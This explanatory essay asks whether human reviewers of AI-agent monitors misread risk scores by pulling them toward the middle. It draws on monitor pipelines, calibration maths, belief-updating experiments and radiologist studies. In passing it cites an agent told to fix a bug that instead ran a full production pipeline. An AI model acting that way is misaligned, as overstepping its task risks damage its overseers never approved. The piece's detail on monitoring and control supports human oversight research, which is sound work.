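# Do human reviewers compress AI risk scores toward the middle?

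## Risk scores, human review and what compression means

Some AI systems now work as agents, in which a language model edits files, runs commands or sends messages with little supervision. Developers often use a second AI system, the monitor, to watch the agent. In the simplest arrangement, the monitor reads what the agent did and produces a risk score, which is the probability it assigns to the action being harmful. A person, called the reviewer (or auditor in some organisations), then looks at the actions with the highest scores and decides what should happen.

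The score helps only if the reviewer reads it correctly. Reviewers may compress scores, which means pulling extreme ones toward the middle, so that 0.98 feels like something nearer 0.9 and 0.02 feels like a real chance of harm. If they do, they will take the monitor's strongest warnings less seriously and spend attention on harmless actions that don't need it.

Nobody seems to have tested this on the people who review AI agents by giving them risk scores that match real frequencies and then measuring their revised probabilities. The evidence comes from laboratory research on judgment, experiments in radiology and fact-checking, and field studies of professionals who work with risk scores. Applying this evidence to AI oversight takes some guesswork.

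### The path of a flagged action

AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that developers run inside their own companies, as monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) note in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*. When a monitor detects something concerning, it triggers either an automated safeguard or human review, according to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Usually, an action triggers one of these responses if its risk score reaches a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.7, for example, every action scored 0.7 or higher becomes a flagged action. The reviewer sees the score and the record of what the agent did, then allows the action, stops it or escalates it to someone with more authority.

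Some monitors block an action until it has clearance, while offline monitors check records after the action has run. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes an offline process in which monitors flag suspicious records and people examine them, judge whether the activity is concerning and choose a response. At that stage, "stopping" means shutting the agent down or undoing the damage.

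Several automated steps may come before human review. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four: probes on the model's internal activations, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. Reviewers therefore see a heavily filtered sample, and low scores rarely reach them unless the cut-off is low or the company also sends them a random sample to check. As a result, most of the compression that could occur in practice is at the top of the scale.

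Many monitors don't produce probabilities. In *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), the evaluation group Apollo Research had 16 language models score coding-agent records for severity, from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic and irreversible harm). A severity of 8 describes how bad something is, so nobody can check it against a frequency as they could a probability of 0.8. The scores also varied a great deal between models. In one case, an agent with orders to fix a bug and write tests ran a full production pipeline instead. The reference severity was 8, but one model scored it 2 and another 7. (The reference came from a pipeline of language models, though it matched the researchers' own view in 99 of 100 hand-checked cases.) A reviewer who has seen scores like these has some reason not to take the next one at face value.

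### Calibration and Bayes' rule

A monitor is calibrated if its scores match how often the actions turn out to be harmful. For example, nine in ten of the actions it scores 0.9 should be harmful. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) define calibration formally in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, for a classifier that predicts a class with a confidence. For every *p*, the predicted class must be right with probability *p* among the cases where the confidence equals *p*.

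A monitor can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. Suppose the base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful, is 1% for some agent. A monitor that gives every action a score of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated, but it can't distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones. A good monitor also has to spread its scores out, and the extreme scores carry most of the information.

The natural scale for that information is log odds. The odds of a probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 0.98 has odds of 49 to 1. The log odds, or logit(*p*), are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.5 has log odds of 0, while 0.98 has about 3.9 and 0.02 about −3.9. The scale stretches differences near 0 and 1, so the step from 0.98 to 0.999 is about as long as the step from 0.5 to 0.95.

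Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, becomes addition on this scale:

$$\text{logit(revised)} = \text{logit(prior)} + \ln\frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{harmful})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{harmless})}$$

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the evidence turns up when the action is harmful than when it is harmless. Independent pieces of evidence each add their own term. Boos, Seer and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Inference*, used a task where the sum is easy to follow. One type of urn holds nine blue balls and one red, and the other type holds the reverse. The urn in play has a 10% chance of being the mostly blue type, so the starting log odds are −2.2. Each ball is put back after it is drawn. Each blue ball adds 2.2 and each red one subtracts 2.2, so three blues and a red bring the total to +2.2, or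 a probability of 0.9.

A calibrated risk score already combines the base rate with the evidence the monitor found in the record. A reviewer who lowers a score of 0.98 because harm is rare therefore counts the rarity twice. The reviewer may properly add only evidence that the monitor missed or had no access to.

### The compression formula

Compression, in its usual mathematical form, is a straight line in log odds with too shallow a slope:

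$$\text{logit(reported)} = \text{logit(pivot)} + \beta\,[\text{logit(score)} - \text{logit(pivot)}], \qquad \beta < 1$$

The pivot is the only score the reviewer reads correctly, and every other score moves toward it. At β = 1 the reviewer reads all scores correctly, and at β = 0 the reviewer ignores them and always answers with the pivot. Boos and colleagues take this line from earlier work by Zhang and Maloney, and it is still in use. *The confidence-noise confidence-boost (CNCB) model of confidence rating data* applies it to people's ratings of their own confidence, where a slope below 1 means they overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones.

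If β = 0.5 and the pivot is 0.5, the reviewer halves the log odds, which is the same as taking the square root of the odds. A score of 0.98 has odds of 49 to 1. The square root is 7 to 1, so the reviewer reads the score as 0.875 and thinks the action has a one in eight chance of being harmless, rather than one in fifty. By the same arithmetic, 0.02 becomes 0.125.

### Why the pivot matters when harm is rare

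The middle of the scale is only one candidate for the pivot. Another is the base rate, and if 1% of actions are harmful the two are a long way apart. With β = 0.5 in both cases:

| Monitor's score | Reading with pivot 0.5 | Reading with pivot 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.875 | 0.41 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.003 |

A reviewer who compresses scores toward 0.5 still mostly trusts high scores but overestimates the risk of ordinary actions, treating a score of 0.01 as 0.09, nine times its value. A reviewer who compresses scores toward the base rate judges ordinary actions about right but treats a score of 0.98 as less than 0.5. At a score of 0.10, the first reviewer overestimates the risk and the second underestimates it, so a correction that helps one would make the other worse.

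The choice of pivot also affects the kind of error. If the pivot is the base rate, the formula reduces to the base rate's log odds plus β times the monitor's evidence. The reviewer then under-responds, moving their judgment toward the score by less than Bayes' rule requires. Psychologists have long called this conservatism, which Boos and colleagues describe as giving prior beliefs too much weight and new evidence too little. If the pivot is 0.5, the reviewer shrinks the base rate's log odds along with the evidence, and so partly ignores that harm is rare.

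Experiments often can't tell these apart, because researchers like to make half of their cases positive. The base rate is then 0.5 and both pivots predict the same answers. (Reviewers may well have a third pivot, the share of flagged actions that turn out to be harmful in their own experience. Given all the filtering, that share could lie almost anywhere.)

### Four things that look like compression

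Suppose reviewers give actions that a company's monitor scored 0.98 an average 0.85 probability of being harmful. That looks like compression, but at least four other things could produce the same average. The most useful extra measurement is how reviewers interpret the score before they examine the case. To get it, the company shows each reviewer the score, "0.98", without the record and asks how likely the action is to be harmful.

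Li and Steyvers (2026) came close to this in *Learning to Trust*. Their 200 participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, saw which colour an AI had picked as more numerous and how confident it was, and judged whether it was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the animation held no evidence about the answer. The fitted line had an average starting slope of 0.69, and participants took a stated confidence of 50% to mean about 65%. Together those figures put the pivot near 0.87, far from the middle. The study is more useful as a model of how to measure compression than as proof of it. The slope varied widely (a standard deviation of 1.8), and the researchers inferred it from right-or-wrong judgments, where careless answering also flattens the line.

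#### A contrary opinion of one's own

When a monitor scores an action at 0.98, the action's record may still look to the reviewer like routine maintenance. If such a record is twelve times as likely for a harmless action as for a harmful one, and the monitor had not already taken that into account, Bayes' rule cuts the odds of harm from 49 to about 4, a probability of 0.80. A reviewer who lowers the score to 0.80 for this reason has not made an error.

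Over many cases, though, correct revisions cancel out. If the monitor is calibrated and the reviewed cases are a fair sample, the correctly revised probabilities of all actions scored 0.98 must average 0.98, so an average of 0.85 means there is an error somewhere. The error might be compression. Reviewers might instead be giving the AI's information too little weight (automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias) or treating their own reading of the case as more informative than it is (overconfidence).

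To separate compression from a pull toward the reviewer's own opinion, researchers need to know what the reviewer thought before seeing the score. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) requires the person's own prediction as an input. It splits the loss from poor decisions into the part caused by following the AI too often or too rarely overall and the part caused by failing to tell in which cases the AI is the better guide. The framework covers a choice between two recommendations, so researchers would have to extend it to probabilities, but they could use the same data. If a reviewer already found the action at least as suspicious as the monitor did and still gives an answer below the score, compression could explain the drop, but a pull toward the reviewer's own opinion could not. Someone who reads the score alone has no opinion about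 the case to be pulled toward.

A reviewer can form a first impression of each action only once, so a study would have to show the score first for some actions and the record first for others.

#### Random error

Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, so errors near either end have more room toward the middle. For example, a reviewer might read a score of 0.98 correctly on average in log odds, but miss by 2 units each time, half the time up and half the time down. The reviewer's answers would be 0.997 and 0.87, which average 0.93, so the scores would look compressed even though the reviewer has no bias toward the middle in log odds.

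Repeated readings of the same score would reveal this, because their median, or their average in log odds, would stay at 0.98. A related effect appears when people answer twice. *Fooling Yourself* (2026), a study of how stories shape probability judgments, points out that an extreme first answer may be partly error, in which case the next answer tends to move back toward the person's underlying belief, which need not be 0.5.

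Noise and compression aren't entirely separate. *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty* discusses the theory that people's minds compensate for noise in their own sense of a probability. If they compensate by leaning on a prior guess, the noise causes real compression, and the median moves too.

#### A justified correction

If only 87.5% of the actions scored 0.98 are harmful, a reviewer who reads 0.98 as 0.875 is right. Overconfident monitors have been common. In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested nine safety classifiers for chatbot conversations and found that several placed most of their predictions between 90% and 100% confidence. Even the best of the nine had an average gap of more than 10 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Calibration can also fail under attack. One classifier detected adversarial prompts very well, but its confidence was still off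 by 35 percentage points on average.

One remedy they tried was temperature scaling, which for a two-way classification divides the log odds by a constant. This is the compression formula with a pivot of 0.5. An engineer who divides by 2 and a reviewer with β = 0.5 change the score in the same way, and whether the change is a repair or a mistake depends on how overconfident the monitor is. Sometimes the constant has to be much larger. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), the language model GPT-4.1 placed pieces in a puzzle with an average confidence of 0.973 but was right 53% of the time. The best constant was 16.5, which lowered the average confidence to 0.531.

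A monitor's own scores can also be too close to the middle. Apollo Research notes that models can over-score mild cases and under-score severe ones. The right response to a probability score with that fault has a slope above 1, meaning that reviewers' estimates should be more spread out than the scores. Comparing the estimates with the scores alone can't distinguish compression from a justified correction. That also requires data on how often actions at each score were harmful, and on what the reviewers knew about that record.

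#### A different view of costs

A reviewer may accept that an action is 98% likely to break a rule and allow it anyway, because the worst result is a lost scratch file. Another may stop an action scored at 2% because it touches a production database. Both may fully believe the score, even though they act as if they doubted it. They differ in their decision threshold, the probability above which stopping or escalating an action is expected to do less harm than letting it pass. Apollo Research treats cut-offs the same way and leaves them to each user's tolerance for risk.

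Nobody can tell from a log of decisions alone whether a reviewer doubts the score or minds the harm less. Asking for a probability as well as a decision usually distinguishes the two. Changing the stakes while keeping the score the same usually does too, because the decisions should change but the stated probabilities should not.

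## How people revise beliefs on weak and strong evidence

These errors are easiest to study in the laboratory, where the experimenter knows the correct probability in every case. Psychologists have compared people's answers with Bayes' rule since the 1960s, and for a long time the results suggested that people revise their beliefs in the right direction but not far enough. That still seems true when the evidence is strong, but people often revise too far when it is weak.

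Nearly all of this research concerns evidence that people must interpret themselves, such as chips drawn from a bag. A risk score is a probability that a monitor has already calculated, and people may respond to it quite differently.

### Bookbags and poker chips

Ward Edwards described the best-known example in *Conservatism in Human Information Processing* (1968). One bag holds 700 red poker chips and 300 blue ones, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. Participants then estimate how likely it is that this is the mostly red bag.

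A red chip is 7/3 times as likely to come from the mostly red bag, and a blue chip is 7/3 times as likely to come from the other one. The four blue chips therefore cancel four of the red ones, which leaves four red chips' worth of evidence:

$$\text{odds} = \left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^4 \approx 30, \qquad \text{probability} \approx 0.97$$

Most people answer about 0.7, which would be correct after a single red chip. The evidence justifies a shift of 3.4 in log odds, but they shift by only 0.85, a quarter as much.

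In *Conservatism in a Simple Probability Inference Task* (1966), Phillips and Edwards asked participants to judge which bag a set of poker chips had been drawn from, and varied how much information each chip carried. Participants were usually less certain than Bayes' rule warranted, but the shortfall was smaller when each chip carried less information.

The economist Daniel Benjamin reviewed the later experiments in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (2019). From about 500 experimental conditions in 21 papers, all of which had people judge between two possibilities, he concluded that "underinference" (under-response to the evidence itself) "is by far the dominant direction of bias". Like Phillips and Edwards, he found it more severe when the evidence was more informative. But in the conditions where people saw a single clue, it always pointed to the right answer at least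 60% of the time, so weaker clues were not tested.

### One card from two decks

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) tested much weaker clues in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*. They replaced the bags with a green and a purple deck of cards. One deck had more spades than diamonds, and the other had the reverse proportions. A computer picked a deck at random and showed one card from it, and the participant divided 100% between the two decks. Each of the 500 participants played 12 rounds. Five of them, chosen at random, received a bonus, and accurate answers raised their chance of getting $100 rather than $10.

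The decks had 337 or 1,665 cards, so the arithmetic was hard to do mentally. The researchers varied the mix of suits to produce 16 strengths of evidence. The weakest evidence made one deck 50.5% likely, and the strongest made it about 95% likely.

Nearly everyone moved toward the correct deck, and on average they moved further for stronger cards. But they moved too far for the weak cards and not far enough for the strong ones. If *S* is the true strength of the evidence, meaning the size of its log likelihood ratio, this curve fits the average perceived strength well:

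$$\hat{S} = 0.88\, S^{0.76}$$

The formula gives these answers:

| Correct probability | True strength | Perceived strength | Answer from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.505 | 0.02 | 0.045 | 0.511 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 1.13 | 0.76 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 2.00 | 0.88 |

People treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. They switched from overreacting to under-responding as the correct probability rose past 0.64. Earlier researchers had mostly tested probabilities above that point, which may explain why they mostly found under-response.

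The fitted curve has a different shape from the compression formula. With a pivot of 0.5 and a slope below 1, the formula shrinks all evidence by the same factor, so when the correct answer is 0.55, it predicts an answer below 0.55. The fitted curve gives 0.56. Moving the pivot to 0.64 doesn't solve the problem, because each participant's two answers must add up to 100%. If the pivot is 0.64 for the purple deck, it must be 0.36 for the green one, and a single straight line with a slope below 1 can't have both pivots.

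If reviewers read risk scores the way these participants read cards, they would take 0.98 to mean about 0.92 (slightly beyond the range of the experiment) and 0.02 to mean about 0.08. They would read scores between 0.36 and 0.64 as slightly further from 0.5 than they are.

Even the strongest single card produced a much milder error than Edwards's 12 chips, perhaps partly because participants saw only one clue. In additional rounds, participants responded less to three cards than to a single card of the same total strength, as Griffin and Tversky had found in 1992. However, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2023) note in a working paper with the same title that the three-card rounds always came later, so people may have become less responsive over time.

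In another test in the working paper, participants could buy cards before seeing them. Most bought at least one when the evidence was too weak to justify the price. When the evidence was strong enough to make three cards the best purchase, 81% bought fewer. So the misjudgment affected which evidence people looked for as well as what they concluded from it.

### Knowing the direction but not the strength

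Augenblick and colleagues explain the curve by arguing that people can easily tell which deck a spade points to but have only a rough sense of how strongly it points there. Someone who knows that their estimate is rough should shift it toward the strength that evidence usually has. This makes weak evidence seem stronger than it is and strong evidence seem weaker.

In their model, people expect the logarithm of strength to vary with variance $\sigma_S^2$, and their own estimates of it have error variance $\sigma_e^2$. The exponent in the fitted curve is then

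$$\beta = \frac{\sigma_S^2}{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

This β is an exponent on strength, not the slope in the compression formula. A person with no idea how strong any clue was would respond to every clue by the same amount, which gives an exponent of 0, while a person who measured strength perfectly would have an exponent of 1. The estimate of 0.76 implies that the variance of people's errors in judging strength is about a third of the variance in strength they expect.

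If this is right, people with a less precise sense of how strong evidence is should make both errors more severely. Participants who scored lower on a short reasoning test did, and so did those whose weighting of the evidence varied more from question to question. The second result may be partly automatic, because anyone who badly misweights evidence will tend to have variable weights. The effect was also larger in the early rounds, before people had much practice.

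The researchers repeated the experiment with another 500 people, this time giving the green deck a one in two, one in three or one in four chance of being the right one. The exponent was 0.61 and the crossing point was 0.68, so the pattern held when the base rate differed from the middle of the scale.

### Basketball, betting and share prices

Card problems resemble a maths exam, so Augenblick and colleagues also tested people on a subject they knew from experience. They recruited 500 basketball fans and described moments in a game between two unnamed teams. In each scenario, the fans learned one team's probability of winning, saw whether the next shot went in, and gave a new probability. The researchers took the correct answers from a calculator built on the results of past games.

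A basket in the first quarter is weak evidence about the final result, while one near the end of the fourth is strong evidence. The fans adjusted for this too little, giving first-quarter events about 1.6 times the proper weight and fourth-quarter events less than two-thirds of it. The exponent was only 0.41, so they were less sensitive to strength than the card players.

The fitted values imply that people switched from overreacting to under-responding at an evidence strength of about 0.21 in log odds, enough to move a probability from 0.50 to 0.55. In the first card experiment, the crossing point was 0.58. In the model, people shade toward the strength they expect, but the model doesn't explain how they form that expectation. The crossing point for a reviewer of AI agents would therefore have to be measured.

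The researchers then studied markets, where people have money at stake and often long experience. They used more than 5 million transactions from the betting exchange Betfair, covering about 260,000 sporting events, and prices from 1996 to 2018 for options on the S&P 500, a US share index. Each option pays an amount that depends on the index's level on a fixed date, so a set of option prices implies a probability for each range of levels.

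The difficulty is that nobody knows the correct probability at each moment. The researchers got around this with a property of Bayes' rule. A person who follows the rule can't expect their own probability to rise or fall on average, because any expected change should already be part of it. If $p_0$ is the probability now and $p_1$ is the next one, then $E[p_1] = p_0$, and it follows that

$$E[(p_1-p_0)^2] = p_0(1-p_0) - E[p_1(1-p_1)]$$

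The left side is the expected movement of the belief, and the right side is the expected fall in uncertainty, with uncertainty measured by $p(1-p)$. On average the two must be equal. Suppose a price implies a probability of 0.50, rises to 0.53 and falls back to 0.50. The total movement is 0.0018, but uncertainty hasn't fallen. This can happen once by chance, but if it keeps happening, traders are overreacting to the news.

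In all five sports, prices moved too much early in the game, when news tends to be weak, and mostly too little near the end. Basketball prices switched from moving too much to moving too little around the end of the third quarter, roughly where the fans in the experiment switched. Option prices moved too much until about ten days before the payment date.

To test the pattern, the researchers fitted lines to average movement against average fall in uncertainty. Correct updating would give a slope of 1 and a line through zero. The slopes for sports ranged from 0.81 for basketball to 0.95 for hockey, and those for options were about 0.7. All the lines started above zero, so prices kept moving even when there was almost nothing to learn.

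This is good evidence that experience and real stakes don't remove the pattern, but weaker evidence about its cause. Time remaining is a stand-in for the strength of the news, and a market price combines the beliefs of many people, weighted by how much they trade. Excess movement can also occur when people give too little weight to their earlier beliefs.

### Rival explanations of under-response

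Enke and Graeber offer a similar account in *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023). As Augenblick and colleagues describe it, people perceive new information noisily, so they adjust their answers toward what they believed before. In the follow-up card experiment, the researchers measured cognitive uncertainty, a person's doubt about their own answer, by asking how certain people were that the best answer lay within one percentage point of theirs.

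Both accounts predict that people who are less sure of their answers will respond less to differences in the strength of evidence. The follow-up experiment is consistent with this, although the estimate was imprecise (−0.54, with a standard error of 0.29). The accounts differ on weak evidence. People who adjust toward their prior belief should under-respond to weak evidence too, whereas people who adjust toward a typical strength should overreact to it, as the card players did.

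Augenblick and colleagues think that how far people revise a belief depends largely on whether they know which way the evidence points. People who can't tell have good reason to stay near their prior belief, while those who can have good reason to revise it by an ordinary amount. A reviewer may face both situations in one case, since a risk score of 0.98 clearly points toward harm but an unusual command in the agent's record could point either way.

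In *Ubiquitous Log Odds* (2012), the source of the compression formula, Zhang and Maloney fitted a straight line in log odds to judgments of frequency, confidence and risk. The line's slope and pivot vary from task to task, so a slope measured in one task should not be assumed to apply to another. On this view the distortion affects probabilities in general, so people could compress both numbers they read on a screen and numbers they work out themselves.

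When both possibilities start out equally likely, compression toward 0.5 looks the same as underweighting the evidence. Augenblick and colleagues point out that the match is exact for a standard formula for distorted probabilities, from Gonzalez and Wu (1999). The two accounts lead to different predictions for more complicated decks.

In the working paper, Augenblick and colleagues gave one deck a clear majority of one suit and left the other almost evenly split. They then changed the share of diamonds in the nearly even deck from 50.5% to 49.5%. This hardly changes the evidence a card gives about the decks, but it moves one of the probabilities on the screen across 50%. If people were misreading probabilities near 50%, their answers should have changed. The estimated exponent was 0.54 in one version and 0.60 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

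So the card players' error seems to come from misjudging the strength of evidence, not from misreading the stated percentages. That is mildly encouraging for risk scores, but the test only varied a percentage around 50%, and reviewers mostly need to read scores near the top of the scale.

#### Reluctance to use the ends of the scale

People may also reach a suitably extreme belief but hesitate to report it, because an answer of 99% looks reckless in a way that 90% doesn't. DuCharme tested this idea in *Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference* (1970). His participants' answers were close to Bayes' rule when the odds were between about 1 to 10 and 10 to 1, but were not extreme enough outside that range. Odds of 10 to 1 are a probability of 0.91, so most scores that would worry a reviewer are in the range where his participants' answers were too moderate.

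If the error comes from the response scale, it should depend on how people answer. Consistent with this, Phillips and Edwards found less conservatism when people gave odds instead of probabilities. The error should also disappear when a reviewer only has to allow or stop an action, because there is no extreme number to avoid.

A preference for answers away from the ends of the scale can't explain why people overreact to weak evidence. According to the working paper, it would pull every answer toward 50%, including those that should be 55%. A dislike of saying "50%" doesn't explain the overreaction either, because 96% of participants answered exactly 50% when the two decks were identical and the card carried no information.

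#### Random error

By the early 1990s, psychologists who ran experiments with bags and chips had concluded that people were too cautious. Others, who asked people general-knowledge questions and how sure they were of their answers, had concluded that people were overconfident. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu showed in *Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence* (1994) that random error can produce both results from the same data.

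A small made-up case shows how. Suppose a reviewer judges 300 actions. The correct probability of harm is 0.9 for 100 of them, 0.5 for another 100 and 0.1 for the rest. The reviewer knows the correct probability each time but sometimes slips by one step when reporting it:

| Correct probability | Reports of 0.1 | Reports of 0.5 | Reports of 0.9 | Average report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 0.82 |
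| 0.5 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Share of actions that were harmful | 18% | 50% | 82% | |

Grouping the actions by their correct probability (along the rows) makes the reviewer look too cautious, because actions that deserved 0.9 received an average of 0.82. Grouping them by the reviewer's rating (down the columns) makes the same reviewer look overconfident. Of the 100 actions rated 0.9, 80 deserved 0.9 and 20 deserved 0.5, so 72 + 10 = 82 were harmful, fewer than the 90 that the rating implies. The researchers who used chips grouped their data the first way, and those who used general-knowledge questions grouped theirs the second way.

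A company that checks its reviewers could make the same mistake. If it compares their average estimate with the monitor's calibrated score, it will see compression. If it then pushes every estimate outward (extremizing), it will raise reports of 0.9 even higher, although only 82% of those actions were harmful. Before it decides that reviewers have a bias, the company needs to check both their average estimate at each monitor score and the share of actions that were harmful at each estimate.

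In the table, the most common report for each group is still correct. But in the card experiment, most participants overweighted weak cards and underweighted strong ones, so occasional slips are unlikely to explain the whole measured effect. They could still explain part of it, and more in experiments where people are tired or careless.

### When people overreact

Under-response to evidence has a well-known opposite, base-rate neglect, in which people give too little weight to what they knew beforehand. Economists often measure the two together with an equation from Grether (1980):

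$$\text{logit(revised)} = \alpha\,\text{logit(prior)} + \gamma\,\ln(\text{likelihood ratio})$$

In Bayes' rule, the weights on the base rate (α) and the evidence (γ) are both 1. An α below 1 is base-rate neglect, and a γ below 1 is under-response to the evidence. Equal weights below 1 compress probability estimates toward 0.5, while lowering only γ compresses them toward the base rate.

When harm is rare, underweighting the base rate pushes a reviewer's estimate up, and underweighting the evidence pushes it down. Suppose that 1% of actions are harmful and the evidence in one record should raise the probability of harm to 0.50. A reviewer who gives the base rate half its proper weight will answer 0.91, while one who gives the evidence half its proper weight will answer 0.09. A reviewer who makes both errors will answer 0.50, the same as a reviewer who makes neither.

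Base-rate neglect can make a belief less extreme even when the new evidence supports it. Suppose a reviewer starts from a score of 0.98 and finds slightly suspicious new evidence in the record, worth 0.2 in log odds. The probability should rise to 0.984. If the reviewer gives the starting point only 80% of its proper weight, the probability falls to 0.965. This looks like compression of the score, but it happens after the reviewer has read the score correctly.

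The follow-up card experiment and the basketball experiment showed only a little base-rate neglect, with an estimated weight of 0.98 on the starting probability in both. The researchers found significant neglect when the new evidence was strong, but none when it was weak. They suggest that the basketball fans took in the starting probability more fully because they saw it before each piece of news. People might neglect a base rate more if they have to remember it.

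How people respond to evidence also depends on the question they are answering. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2024) found that people under-responded to information when they inferred an underlying state from it and overreacted to the same information when they forecast an outcome. For a reviewer, "Is this agent trying to steal data?" is a question about a state, and "How much data will it take next?" is a forecast. Reviewers who are slow to accept that an agent is misbehaving could still overreact when they predict what it will do.

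Complexity may also make people overreact. In *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (2024), Ba, Bohren and Imas model people as first simplifying a problem by focusing on whatever stands out, then processing the simplified version imprecisely. Their model predicts overreaction when the environment is complex. An agent's record can run to thousands of steps, and one alarming command may stand out among them. So the under-response that people show with two bags and a dozen chips may not carry over to someone searching a long log. Surprise may lead to overreaction too. Augenblick and colleagues cite Kieren, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2024), who found that people overreact to evidence that contradicts earlier evidence.

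### Interpreting evidence and reading a stated probability

People judging the chips, cards and basketball scenarios had to work out for themselves how much a piece of evidence should change a probability, as did bettors and option traders responding to news. These results apply most directly to what reviewers do after seeing the score, when they read the record and decide whether it contains anything the monitor missed.

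These findings might still apply to the score itself if reviewers treat it as a clue of uncertain quality. A reviewer who doesn't know how good the monitor is can see that 0.98 is a warning but has to guess how much weight to give it. In a similar situation in the working paper, participants saw a card that was equally likely to be almost uninformative or about 81% reliable. The correct answer was 0.66, and they gave 0.62 on average. When the almost uninformative possibility pointed slightly the other way, they gave 0.61. A reviewer who knows that the monitor is calibrated doesn't have to guess and can accept the number.

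Experiments in which people only read and use a stated probability give mixed results. Using the starting probabilities in the follow-up card experiment and the basketball experiment was a similar task, since the researchers supplied them. A weight of 0.98 means people used them almost in full. However, the green deck's starting probability was always between 0.25 and 0.5, and after the first shot in each basketball scenario, the fans were starting from their own earlier answers.

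The best-known evidence of distortion comes from choices between gambles. The experimenter states the chances outright, so participants have nothing to infer. In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), Tversky and Kahneman found that people choose as though small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones were smaller. They described this with a weighting function:

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

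Their median estimate of γ for losses was 0.69. At that value, a 98% chance of a loss gets a weight of 0.91 in the choice, and a 2% chance gets a weight of 0.06. This resembles compression, and it happens even when people can see the probabilities.

But these weights describe choices, and Kahneman and Tversky warned against treating them as beliefs. A person may know that a loss is 98% likely and still take the gamble for the 2% chance of losing nothing. Similarly, a reviewer could repeat the score correctly when asked and then allow the action as if the danger were smaller.

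## Experiments that show people calibrated AI probabilities

Two large experiments resemble a reviewer's job more closely than experiments with cards or gambles do. In each, people examined a case, saw an AI's probability for it and gave their own. Radiologists read chest X-rays in one experiment, and members of the public checked whether statements were true in the other. Both groups gave the AI too little weight, apparently for different reasons. The radiologists discounted the AI, which looks like compression. The fact-checkers mostly trusted their own judgment too much, and their answers were too extreme.

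Neither group was watching AI agents, so the sizes of these errors may not carry over to people who do.

### Radiologists and chest X-rays

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists diagnose past patients of Stanford's hospital system. For each possible finding, the radiologists set a slider to the probability that it was present and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities in or around the heart.

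The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays, which gives a probability for each finding based only on the image. Depending on the experimental condition, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the AI's probabilities, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, or all three. Beforehand, they read about the AI's accuracy, studied 50 examples of its output and passed a comprehension test. About 60% had already worked with AI tools for radiology.

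The researchers used three designs:

- 159 radiologists read each patient's X-ray once, with 15 patients in each condition.
- 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then read them again with it.

The second and third designs are the useful ones for measuring compression because they record the same person's judgment of the same case with and without the score.

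Most of these findings have no definitive test. The researchers therefore asked five experienced chest specialists how likely each finding was, averaged their probabilities, and counted the finding as present if the average was above 0.5. "Accuracy" in this study means agreement with those specialists.

The radiologists had a good deal to gain from the AI. One standard measure of accuracy is the chance that a case with the finding gets a higher probability than a case without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AI scored 0.85, higher than 78% of the radiologists. The best rule for combining the AI's probability with a radiologist's opinion would have reached 0.88.

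Seeing the AI's probabilities reduced the average distance between the radiologists' answers and the AI's by 18.3%, but their answers got no closer to the specialists' verdicts on average. Clinical history, by comparison, reduced their average error by 4.0%.

The average effect was zero because gains and losses cancelled out. The radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and got worse when its score was in the middle of the scale. They also improved on cases where they had been unsure, and got worse where they had been confident that nothing was wrong. Extra information can't make someone's judgments worse on average if they apply Bayes' rule with correct beliefs about its quality, so the radiologists were making some error in how they used the score.

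### The radiologists' weights

To find the error, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of Grether's equation, with one weight for the AI's evidence and another for the radiologist's own opinion:

$$\text{logit(revised)} = b \times \text{AI's evidence} + d \times \text{logit(own opinion)}$$

The researchers estimated the AI's evidence from the data as a log likelihood ratio, so the weights don't depend on the algorithm's scores being accurate. If the AI's evidence and the radiologist's own evidence are independent, Bayes' rule gives both a weight of 1. The researchers estimated that radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own a weight of 0.88. They call this automation neglect because the weight on the AI's evidence is the smaller of the two.

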